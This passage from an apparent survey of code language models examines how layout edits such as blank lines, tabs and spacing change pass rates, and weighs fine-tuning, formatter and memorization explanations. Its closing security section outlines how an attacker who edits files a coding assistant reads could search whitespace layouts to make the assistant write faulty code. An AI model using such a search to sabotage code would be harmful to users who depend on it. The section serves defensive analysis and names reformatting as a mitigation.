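Li and colleagues tested only the top-right and bottom-left cells, which differ in both the space and the token split. Testing the model on the other two cells would show which difference matters. If accuracy depends on the column, the cause is the token split, and if it depends on the row, the cause is the space itself. If results flip about equally often between any two cells, with no overall loss in either direction, near ties are the likely explanation.

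Testing whether models react to blank lines because they are rare or because they carry information would require training new models. A team could train three small models on the same code, changing only the blank lines. The first model's code would have very few, the second's would have many, always between blocks, and the third's would have just as many at random places. If rarity is the cause, the second and third models should both be less sensitive than the first to a blank line in the middle of a block. If models use blank lines as clues, the second should be the most sensitive, because in its training data a blank line always meant that a block had ended.

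Training of this kind is practical, since Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models in three to five days each on eight processors. Models of that size may be too weak to solve many programming problems, but they wouldn't have to, because the experimenter could measure how much a blank line raises the probability that the next line starts a new block.

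## Can training or reformatting remove the sensitivity?

Developers can try to make a model less sensitive to layout by training it on untidy code, or they can tidy each prompt before giving it to the model. Researchers have tried versions of both, but few of their results separate the effect of layout changes from that of other edits.

### Fine-tuning on edited code

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodeFort*, fine-tuned three CodeGen-mono models on programs altered with the *ReCode* edits. They built the training material in these steps:

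1. They took programs from The Stack, a large collection of openly licensed source code.
2. For a quarter of the programs, they made a second version with at most two kinds of random edit.
3. They lined up the two versions and marked every token. A token could be unchanged, changed with no effect on the rest of the program (an added blank line), or changed in a way that the rest has to follow (a renamed variable).
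4. They trained the model to predict each next token in both versions, skipping tokens from edits with no effect on the rest. The model therefore sees stray blank lines but doesn't learn to write them.

They also added a penalty for letting the edit change the model's predictions. For every unchanged token, let p be the model's forecast after the edited text and q its forecast after the original text. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all possible next tokens t:

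D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

The penalty is zero when the model makes the same predictions for the original and altered code. If someone adds a blank line after `total = 0`, the penalty pushes the model to continue `for n in numbers:` as it would have without the blank line. Another penalty is meant to reduce sensitivity to renaming, and it compares the model's predictions with and without a tenth of the variable and function names hidden.

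If blank lines help predict what comes next, a model trained this way loses some useful information, so its ordinary accuracy may fall slightly.

### Results for format edits

The tests combine HumanEval and MBPP, with ten versions of each edit. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved from the original partial-code prompt, then the percentage solved in the worst case over all the format edits:

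| Training | 350M model | 2B model | 6B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 → 9.5 | 44.8 → 24.5 | 52.7 → 25.5 |
| Ordinary code only | 29.2 → 16.0 | 46.2 → 32.0 | 54.5 → 35.8 |
| Edited code mixed in | 30.1 → 18.6 | 46.0 → 34.5 | 53.0 → 42.2 |
| Full method | 31.0 → 21.6 | 45.0 → 34.4 | 53.2 → 44.9 |

The full method reduced the 6B model's Robust Drop from 52 per cent to 16 per cent, while training on ordinary code reduced it to 34 per cent. For the 2B model, the full method did no better than mixing in edited code alone.

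More than half of the total improvement in every model came from training on ordinary code. That part can't be due to practice with the edits, because the models hadn't seen any. The Stack may contain more varied layouts than CodeGen's earlier training data. The models may also have become more consistent across samples, which would raise a worst-of-ten score even on unedited prompts. Zhang and colleagues sampled five outputs per prompt and did not report a control with unedited prompts.

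Compared with training on ordinary code, the full method slightly lowered the 6B and 2B models' scores on original prompts. The 6B model lost 1.3 points with partial code and 2.2 points without it, and the 2B model lost 1.2 and 1.4 points. The smallest model improved slightly in both settings.

Averaged over the three models and all four categories of edit, the robust pass rate rose by 6.95 points, from 14.79 to 21.74 per cent. The gain was only 5.68 points for format edits, which change layout, but 17.94 for syntax edits. Most of the syntax gain came from dead code, where the 6B model's score rose from 3.3 to 41.2 per cent.

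The format gain is also uneven. These are the 6B model's scores under single edits, in per cent:

| Edit | Ordinary code only | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Random blank lines | 39.7 | 48.6 |
| Docstring to comments | 50.3 | 51.3 |
| Longest line split | 52.1 | 51.8 |
| Random capitals in the function name | 27.0 | 26.8 |
| Function name in camelCase | 40.5 | 38.6 |

Almost all of the improvement was on blank lines, the format edit that had done the most damage before training. Random capitals in the function name were as harmful after training as before, yet the paper uses a function renamed `remOve_dIrty_cHarS` as an example of the edits on which its method helped most.

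The results don't include a tab edit. Tabs would be an interesting case because the rest of a Python program has to match them, just as it has to use a renamed variable's new name.

### What each part contributed

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts separately on the 350M model. The format scores, in per cent, were:

| Training | Original prompts | Worst case, format edits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code only | 29.2 | 16.0 |
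| Edited code replaces a quarter of the originals | 30.1 | 18.6 |
| The same, skipping inserted tokens | 30.0 | 19.1 |
| Edited code added, originals kept, inserted tokens skipped | 31.6 | 18.7 |
| The same, with the penalty for differing forecasts | 31.3 | 18.4 |
| Full method | 31.0 | 21.6 |

Mixing edited code into the training data made the clearest difference. Skipping the inserted tokens added half a point. The penalty for differing predictions didn't help with layout, though it helped with dead code. The full method's extra three points appear only when all the parts are combined. The parts may reinforce one another, or chance differences between training runs may explain some of the gain.

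Contrastive learning trains a model to give the two versions of a program similar internal states. It had little effect when Zhang and colleagues applied it to whole programs, raising the average robust pass rate over all categories from 7.52 to 7.79 per cent.

One of the published examples shows what an improvement looks like. The task is to count the elements that come before the first tuple in a list of values, and the prompt includes the line that opens the loop. After two blank lines were added, the 6B baseline and the model trained with the full method completed it differently:

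```python
# baseline
        if isinstance(ele, tuple):
            return count_first_elements(ele)
        else:
            return count

# full method
        if isinstance(ele, tuple):
            return count
    return len(test_tup)
```

For `(1, 5, 7, (4, 6), 10)` the answer should be 3. The baseline's function stops at the first element and returns 0.

Training and testing use the same kinds of edit, so the study doesn't show whether the method would help with an unfamiliar edit, such as adding a space after a dot. A stricter experiment would leave blank-line edits out of training but include them in the tests.

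### Rewarding a model for rewriting programs

*SemRep* comes closer to such a test because its training doesn't use a fixed list of edits. The model receives a program and must write a different one that behaves the same way. It gets one reward if the new program compiles and another if its outputs match the original's on a set of tests. Exact copies get no reward, but small changes such as new comments or names are allowed. In a second stage, the model learns to make requested changes and gets a further reward if the result passes the tests of the new behaviour.

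The finished system also works in two steps. It first writes an equivalent version of the user's code and then edits that version.

The comparison model had the same total amount of training but practised only requested changes. These are the results on EditBench before and after a mixture of format, wording and syntax edits:

| Model | Solved before (%) | Solved after (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
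| QwQ-32B | 50.93 | 47.22 | 76.85 |
| QwQ-32B, trained on requested changes only | 53.70 | 50.93 | 75.00 |
| QwQ-32B with *SemRep* | 57.41 | 53.70 | 88.89 |
| GPT o4-mini | 57.41 | 53.70 | 83.33 |

All these percentages fit a set of 108 tasks. The *SemRep* model solved four fewer tasks after the edits, the same net loss as the untrained model, so the training didn't reduce the fall in accuracy. It did reduce the number of tasks whose test results changed, from 27 for the comparison model to 12. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.008).

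The paper describes this as 6.7 per cent better consistency than the comparison model, but the advantage over that model is 13.9 points. The 6.7 per cent figure matches the ratio to GPT o4-mini's score.

Some of the added stability may come from the rewriting step rather than the training. Rewriting untidy code could remove the odd layout before the real edit begins. The paper measures the effects of rewriting and training separately for accuracy but not for consistency. It also gives no separate result for format edits, so most of the improvement could be on the other two kinds of edit.

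### Training on one edit and testing on another

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, tested transfer between edits directly, using edits to task descriptions. They fine-tuned StarCoderBase-1B, a small open model, on descriptions with one kind of damage and tested it on others. The table gives the percentage of 161 HumanEval problems solved:

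| Training descriptions | Original | Typing errors | Swapped letters | Random capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.3 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Undamaged | 21.3 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| Typing errors | 18.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 | 16.0 |
| Swapped letters | 18.6 | 15.4 | 16.8 | 16.3 |
| Random capitals | 19.6 | 17.3 | 18.1 | 16.3 |

Training on typing errors or swapped letters helped with random capitals about as much as training on capitals did. The gain over training on undamaged text was at most 1.5 points, or two or three problems, so this is weak evidence of transfer.

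The model trained on undamaged text solved the most problems containing typing errors or swapped letters. With typing errors, its relative drop was 17.8 per cent, compared with 11.7 per cent for the model trained on capitals. The model trained on capitals had the smaller drop, even though it solved slightly fewer of the damaged problems, because it also solved fewer of the original ones.

As in *CodeFort*, most of the benefit came from ordinary fine-tuning. Across six model configurations, fine-tuning on undamaged descriptions reduced the average drop from 78.2 per cent to 12.8, and fine-tuning on damaged ones reduced it to 8.2. The starting figure is suspiciously high, since older models had much smaller drops even on the worst of five versions. A fault in how the models received the damaged prompts before fine-tuning could explain part of it.

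*Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much lighter method, which changes only one layer of a model using a single pair of prompts, one clean and one damaged. The method replaces the damaged prompt's hidden states with the clean prompt's, one layer at a time, and checks whether the answer recovers. It then adjusts the layer where this helps most, so that the two prompts produce similar states there.

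Adjusting a model for one kind of damage restored, on average, about 30 per cent of the accuracy lost on other problems with the same kind of damage. The experiment covered 20 kinds, including extra spaces inside words, missing spaces and stray capitals. Each adjusted model was tested only on the kind of damage it was adjusted for, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to other kinds. The test also used only prompts on which the pass rate had fallen by at least 0.3. If some of those falls were due to chance, part of the recovery would have happened without the adjustment.

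### Repairing the description first

Rabbi and colleagues tried to clean up the model's input without changing the model. They instructed Magicoder-7B to fix grammar, spelling and typing errors in each damaged docstring, put the repaired text back into the prompt, and had the same model write the code.

| Language | Newly solved (%) | Newly failed (%) | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 6.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
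| Java | 7.4 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| JavaScript | 11.7 | 4.6 | 7.1 |

The figures are averages over ten kinds of damage. Repair worked best on stray spaces and altered characters. It did little for synonyms or text translated into another language and back, because those descriptions are already correct English. Repair sometimes moved the text further from its original meaning.

Some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance. Applying the repair to undamaged descriptions would also be useful, because a real assistant would receive both kinds without labels.

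A similar method did worse in the model-editing study by Liu and colleagues, where having models clean their own prompts over several rounds lowered accuracy in six of eight settings. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the pass rate on descriptions with missing and mistyped letters fell from 30 to 1.4 per cent on HumanEval but rose from 19 to 44.4 per cent on MBPP. Liu and colleagues suggest that HumanEval's descriptions are more likely to change in meaning over the rounds because they are longer.

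Description repair can in principle handle new kinds of typing error because it doesn't depend on a list of known edits. It doesn't change the layout of the code, which Rabbi and colleagues say would need a different, code-specific method.

### Running a formatter on the prompt

An automatic formatter, which rewrites code in a standard style, can remove the sensitivity to some edits without any training. If the formatter F produces the same text from the original prompt x and the edited prompt e(x), so that F(e(x)) = F(x), the model receives identical input. With greedy decoding, the edit then cannot change the answer. This holds for any edit that the formatter reverses, including untested ones.

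Many edits are outside its reach, though. For a typical Python formatter such as Black:

| Edit | Does formatting undo it? |
|---|---|
| Tabs for spaces | yes |
| Extra spaces between grammar tokens | yes |
| Longest line split | usually, if the joined line is short enough |
| One blank line between statements | no, Black keeps it |
| Docstring to comments | no |
| Changed case in names | no |
| Capitals or stray spaces in the description | no |

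Reformatting does not fully handle blank lines, which were the most harmful format edit in the older tests. A stricter tool could delete all blank lines inside functions, but that would also remove the ones programmers use to separate blocks.

Formatters also need code that they can parse, and unfinished code often fails this test. The partial-code prompt for `sum_factorials` ends with `for n in numbers:`, which is a syntax error without a loop body. One way around this is to add a placeholder, format the file and then remove the placeholder:

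```python
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        pass
```

This works when the prompt stops at the end of a line. If it stops halfway through an expression, the tool also has to close any open brackets and supply the missing parts.

The experiment by Pan and colleagues suggests how much formatting would help more recent models, because running a formatter on their stripped programs would roughly restore the tidy versions. The models scored slightly higher on average without the layout, so formatting would have brought no overall gain there. Formatting might help more with tabs, which lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MBPP score by 15 per cent. The assistant could convert tabs to spaces before the model reads the file and convert the answer back afterwards, which would also prevent many TabErrors.

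Reformatting prompts in a standard style can make the answers consistent without making them correct. On a problem that a model only just solves or only just fails, the standard style may happen to produce the wrong program, and then every layout of that prompt will produce the same wrong program.

In a coding agent, the formatted text also has to match the files on disk. If the model reads a formatted copy and quotes a line from it, an edit tool that requires an exact match won't find that line in the original. Formatting the files themselves avoids the mismatch, but the user then gets a patch full of spacing changes unrelated to the task.

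## What does a lower score show about the model?

A lower score after a layout edit shows that a model solved fewer problems from the edited prompts. Researchers often draw a larger conclusion, that the model doesn't really understand code. Written out, the argument is:

1. The edit leaves the task and the program's behaviour unchanged.
2. A system that understood the program would do equally well on both versions.
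3. The model succeeds on one version and fails on the other.
4. So the model relies on how the code looks rather than on what it does.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) make most of this argument explicitly in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* They write that maintaining a program requires understanding it well enough to predict its behaviour, regardless of how it was coded. They tested structural edits, but Li and colleagues reason similarly about spaces and letter case, suggesting that badly split names may "fundamentally limit" a model's comprehension of code.

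### What a changed result shows

Most layout edits leave the program unchanged, apart from cases such as the tab-indented prompt that leads to a TabError. They could still arguably change the task, because a base model may be matching a careless-looking file by continuing it with careless code. This argument is somewhat plausible for the models of 2022, but much less so for an instruction-tuned model asked to solve a problem.

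A changed result can also be weak evidence about what a model understands, even when random sampling didn't cause it. When Li and colleagues changed the case of names, their models gained almost as many correct answers as they lost. A loss doesn't prove that a model failed to understand a program, because by the same reasoning a gain would prove that changing the case of names made it understand one. More plausibly, many of these problems were near the limit of what the models could solve. If so, a changed result shows that the model's understanding of the program was unreliable rather than absent.

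### Does understanding guarantee the same answer?

This is the hardest premise to defend, and the experiments by Spiess and colleagues show why. They used CRUXEval, a benchmark that gives a model a short Python function and an input and asks for the exact output. They altered the functions in two ways. They changed the structure, for example by swapping operands or adding dead code, and they replaced variable names with common but irrelevant ones from real projects. The table gives the share of correct answers, in per cent:

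| Model | Original code | Structure changed | Names changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro look identical on the original code, so the edits clearly reveal something that the ordinary score hides, but it is less obvious what. The same study includes inputs that make a function crash, and GPT-5.2 named the right error for only 15 per cent of them. The prompt called for a literal value and didn't mention errors. With an added instruction about errors and one example, the figure rose to 81 per cent. The model had an ability that the first prompt didn't bring out, and an odd layout might suppress an ability in the same way.

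A programmer may reasonably answer that a hidden ability is of no use. Spiess and colleagues treat correct prediction across variations as a proxy for understanding, and by that standard an inconsistent model understands less. Understanding measured this way comes in degrees and differs from program to program. When they kept the code the same and gave each program ten new inputs, GPT-5.2 predicted the right output 79.6 per cent of the time. It was right on all ten inputs for 56 per cent of the programs, whereas randomly distributed errors would have produced that result for only about 10 per cent. GPT-5.2 was therefore dependable on more than half the programs, and its errors were concentrated in the rest.

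If changing the layout flips more results than chance would explain, layout has some influence on the model, but this does not show that the model relies on the code's appearance rather than its behaviour. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B solved about three-quarters of the original inputs and kept the same result on 94 per cent of the altered ones. It could hardly have done this from surface patterns alone, unless it had already seen the answers.

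### Accidental regularities

Wang and colleagues suggest that strong models may exploit "spurious correlation", meaning accidental regularities in the data that raise the pass rate but don't hold when the prompt changes. This would explain why a model can have a high Robust Pass without a low Robust Drop. On HumanEval with format edits, CodeGen-6B-mono ranks second of nine models by Robust Pass but sixth by Robust Drop, while CodeGen-2B-multi ranks fifth by Robust Pass and first by Robust Drop.

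Such a reversal can happen without accidental regularities. CodeGen-2B-multi solved 48 problems before the edits and 34 under all of them, while CodeGen-6B-mono went from 85 to 45. The extra problems that a better model solves are usually harder, and it may solve many of them by a small margin. Any disturbance would then make it fail on more of the problems it had solved than a weaker model would.

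Sampling the model repeatedly on the unedited prompt could help separate the two explanations. If the model solves a problem 99 times in 100 and then fails nearly every time after one blank line is added, it probably depends on the layout. If it solved the unedited version only 60 times in 100, the problem was already near the limit of what the model can solve.

Under format edits, the two 6B CodeGen models had smaller drops than InCoder-6B and GPT-J on both HumanEval and MBPP, although the difference from InCoder-6B on HumanEval was less than one point. Wang and colleagues write that the CodeGen models do worse on the relative scores than InCoder and GPT-J models of the same size, and they take this as a sign of spurious features, but the pattern does not hold for the drop under format edits.

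### Did the model remember the answer?

HumanEval has been public since 2021, and partial-code prompts contain half of a published solution. A model that had memorized the benchmark might reproduce the rest of the solution when given the original prompt, but not when given an edited one.

*Learned or Memorized?*, presented in April 2026, bases a sensitivity score on the assumption that accuracy falls abruptly when small edits disturb memorized text, and gradually when the model has learned a general method. The study covers eight open code models and 19 benchmarks. For each problem, the researchers made five increasingly altered versions, either by paraphrasing the description or by giving more and more variables random names. They did not edit the layout. They collected three answers per version and took the largest fall in accuracy between neighbouring levels as the score.

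StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS, a large collection of programming problems, while most models scored below 0.4 on most code generation benchmarks. The study treats this as a sign that APPS was in StarCoder's training data. But scores were also low on two benchmarks that researchers often suspect of having leaked into training data. They were 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a set of real Java bugs, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair benchmarks, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a set of security patches.

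The study itself gives two explanations for each kind of result:

| Sensitivity | If the model memorized the item | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| High | the edit broke its recall | it knows too little to handle the variant |
| Low | it saw so many copies that its recall tolerates small changes | it learned a general method |

The score alone can't show whether a model memorized a problem. The researchers didn't know what was in the training data, and they concede that renaming variables may be too small a change to disrupt recall of some memorized items. Layout edits change even less, since they leave every word in place. When Liu and colleagues changed the layout of half-written HumanEval functions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved only one or two fewer problems. The model may not have been reproducing memorized code, or it may have been able to do so despite the changed layout.

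The results for GPT-5.2 on CRUXEval look more like recall. The model scored 99 per cent with the published functions, inputs and prompt, and between 76 and 80 per cent when the researchers changed any one of them:

| What changed | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1 |
| The inputs | 79.6 |
| The structure of the code | 76.4 |
| The variable names | 75.8 |
| The wording of the prompt | 76.2 |

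Spiess and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and other explanations are possible. The reworded prompt included an instruction to consider errors, and in about 4 per cent of cases the model then wrongly predicted an error. The researchers also used a commercial service's default settings, so a difference in settings between the runs could produce a similar gap.

A better test would apply the same edits to old and new problems of equal difficulty. LBPP, one of the 19 benchmarks in *Learned or Memorized?*, has 161 Python problems written to be absent from any training data that existed at its release in July 2024. If blank lines lowered the score of a model released before then much more on HumanEval than on LBPP, memorization would be the likely reason.

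### People also depend on layout

If understanding guaranteed indifference to layout, programmers ought to read code equally well with and without indentation. Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues, in *Indentation in Source Code* (2023), tested this with ten students and ten professional developers. Each participant read Java programs made of `if` statements and print commands and said what they would print. Here is a short program of that kind, written in two ways:

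```java
if (a == 7) {
    if (b == 3) {
        print("K");
    } else {
        print("M");
    }
} else {
    print("R");
}

if (a == 7) {
if (b == 3) {
print("K");
} else {
print("M");
}
} else {
print("R");
}
```

If `a` is 5, a reader of the indented version can follow the left edge down to the last `else`. Without indentation, the reader has to work out which `else` belongs to which `if`. Participants took 48 seconds on average with indentation and 134 seconds without it, which is 179 per cent longer. The professionals were not significantly faster than the students. Timing continued after a wrong answer, so the times don't show how much of the delay came from mistakes.

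Morzeck and colleagues list twelve earlier experiments on indentation, from 1974 to 2019. Seven found no effect, four found an effect, and one was unclear. In *Indentation* (2019), by Bauer, Siegmund and colleagues, participants worked out the output of 17-line Java programs indented by zero, two, four or eight spaces. They were right 73 per cent of the time with no indentation and 77 per cent with four spaces, and none of the differences in accuracy or time was significant. But a software fault left usable data from only 22 of the 39 participants, and the researchers estimated they would have needed 304 to detect a small effect.

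The choice of task probably explains much of the disagreement. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) points out that an experiment on indentation needs a task that depends on the code's block structure, or it will wrongly show that indentation doesn't matter. Morzeck and colleagues chose code in which readers gain a lot by skipping blocks, and they expect much smaller effects in industrial code. Task choice also matters when testing models. Most of the benchmark functions in the layout tests are short, and a model that handles odd layout in them might still fail to track the block structure of a long, deeply nested file.

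Bad layout can also make people miss errors. Morzeck and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Albayrak and Davenport in which 88 first-year students looked for errors in about 100 lines of Java. Students whose copy had faulty indentation found 25 per cent fewer errors. Experience doesn't necessarily help. Bauer and colleagues cite an older finding by Soloway and Ehrlich that experts performed worse when code violated their expectations.

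A model can understand code and still use layout as an aid, so a lower score when the layout is removed is compatible with understanding. Similarly, a programmer can understand `if` statements and still make more mistakes reading them without the usual layout.

The comparison with people doesn't excuse every model failure, though. The human experiments removed all the indentation or changed its depth, while many of the model tests added only a blank line or a space inside `()`. A person would hardly notice that space, although none of these experiments tested it. When Pan and colleagues removed the indentation from whole programs in Java, C++ and C#, their models solved about as many problems as before. The models in that study seemed to rely on indentation less than people do, but the models Li and colleagues tested sometimes failed after changes that probably wouldn't trouble a person.

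People can also take longer to read untidy code. A model that answers directly does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so extra difficulty can only appear as errors. A model that reasons first can write more before answering, so the number of tokens it uses may match human reading time more closely than its pass rate does.

### Comparing two models

Someone choosing between models can ignore the question of understanding, but not the effect of layout. A single spacing rule was enough to reorder the four models that Li and colleagues found within a point of each other in Java. The table shows how those four did over all sixteen versions of the Java inputs, the original and fifteen edited ones, in per cent:

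| Model | Original | Lowest | Highest | Average | Times ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 58.0 | 53.1 | 58.7 | 56.9 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 57.4 | 56.3 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 57.4 | 55.4 | 58.1 | 57.0 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.2 | 54.1 | 58.7 | 56.6 | 2 |

The two DeepSeek models tie for first place on the remaining version. On the original inputs, the 33B model trails the 6.7B model by 0.65 points. Averaged over all sixteen versions, it leads by 0.8 points, with results on individual versions ranging from 1.3 points behind to 4 points ahead. A leaderboard that used only the original inputs would put the 6.7B model first, but that ranking is weak evidence of which model would serve a user better.

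Larger gaps between models are safer to rely on. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B scored 70.4 per cent on the original inputs, and even its worst result, 67.1 per cent, is well above the best result of any of these four models.

A fair comparison would run both models on the same set of layouts and report the average difference with its range. The choice of layouts matters, because including a space after every operator gives weight to a style that few people use. The comparison would also need to allow for the limited number of problems, since a score near 57 per cent on 774 inputs has a standard error of about 1.8 points even with the layout unchanged.

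### Security

A small drop in score under random edits is weak evidence of what a deliberate attacker could do. Someone who can change a file that a coding assistant will read, and who wants the assistant to write faulty code, has good reason to alter the whitespace because human reviewers tend to ignore it.

A model that solves a problem in all five of the random versions that Wang and colleagues use could still fail on many other layouts. Even if 45 per cent of the possible layouts made it fail, it would pass five random ones about 5 per cent of the time (0.55⁵). Testing many problems gives a good estimate of the average risk, but an attacker only has to find one layout that makes the model fail on one problem.

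If one layout in 1,000 makes the model fail, five random edits have a 0.5 per cent chance of finding one. An attacker who tries 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance, and with an open model can try as many as the budget allows without anyone noticing. A program with 100 places for an optional space has 2¹⁰⁰ possible spacings, or about 10³⁰, so the supply is practically unlimited. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which deliberately chosen changes to token boundaries significantly worsened models' predictions, so a search may well find failures that random edits miss.

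The scores also don't measure security, because unit tests check only whether a function returns the expected results, and a function with a security hole can pass them all. A model could have a Robust Drop of zero and still write less secure code under some layouts. A security test would have to search for harmful layouts and check the generated code for vulnerabilities. Running a formatter on the file first would remove most of the attacker's control over spacing.
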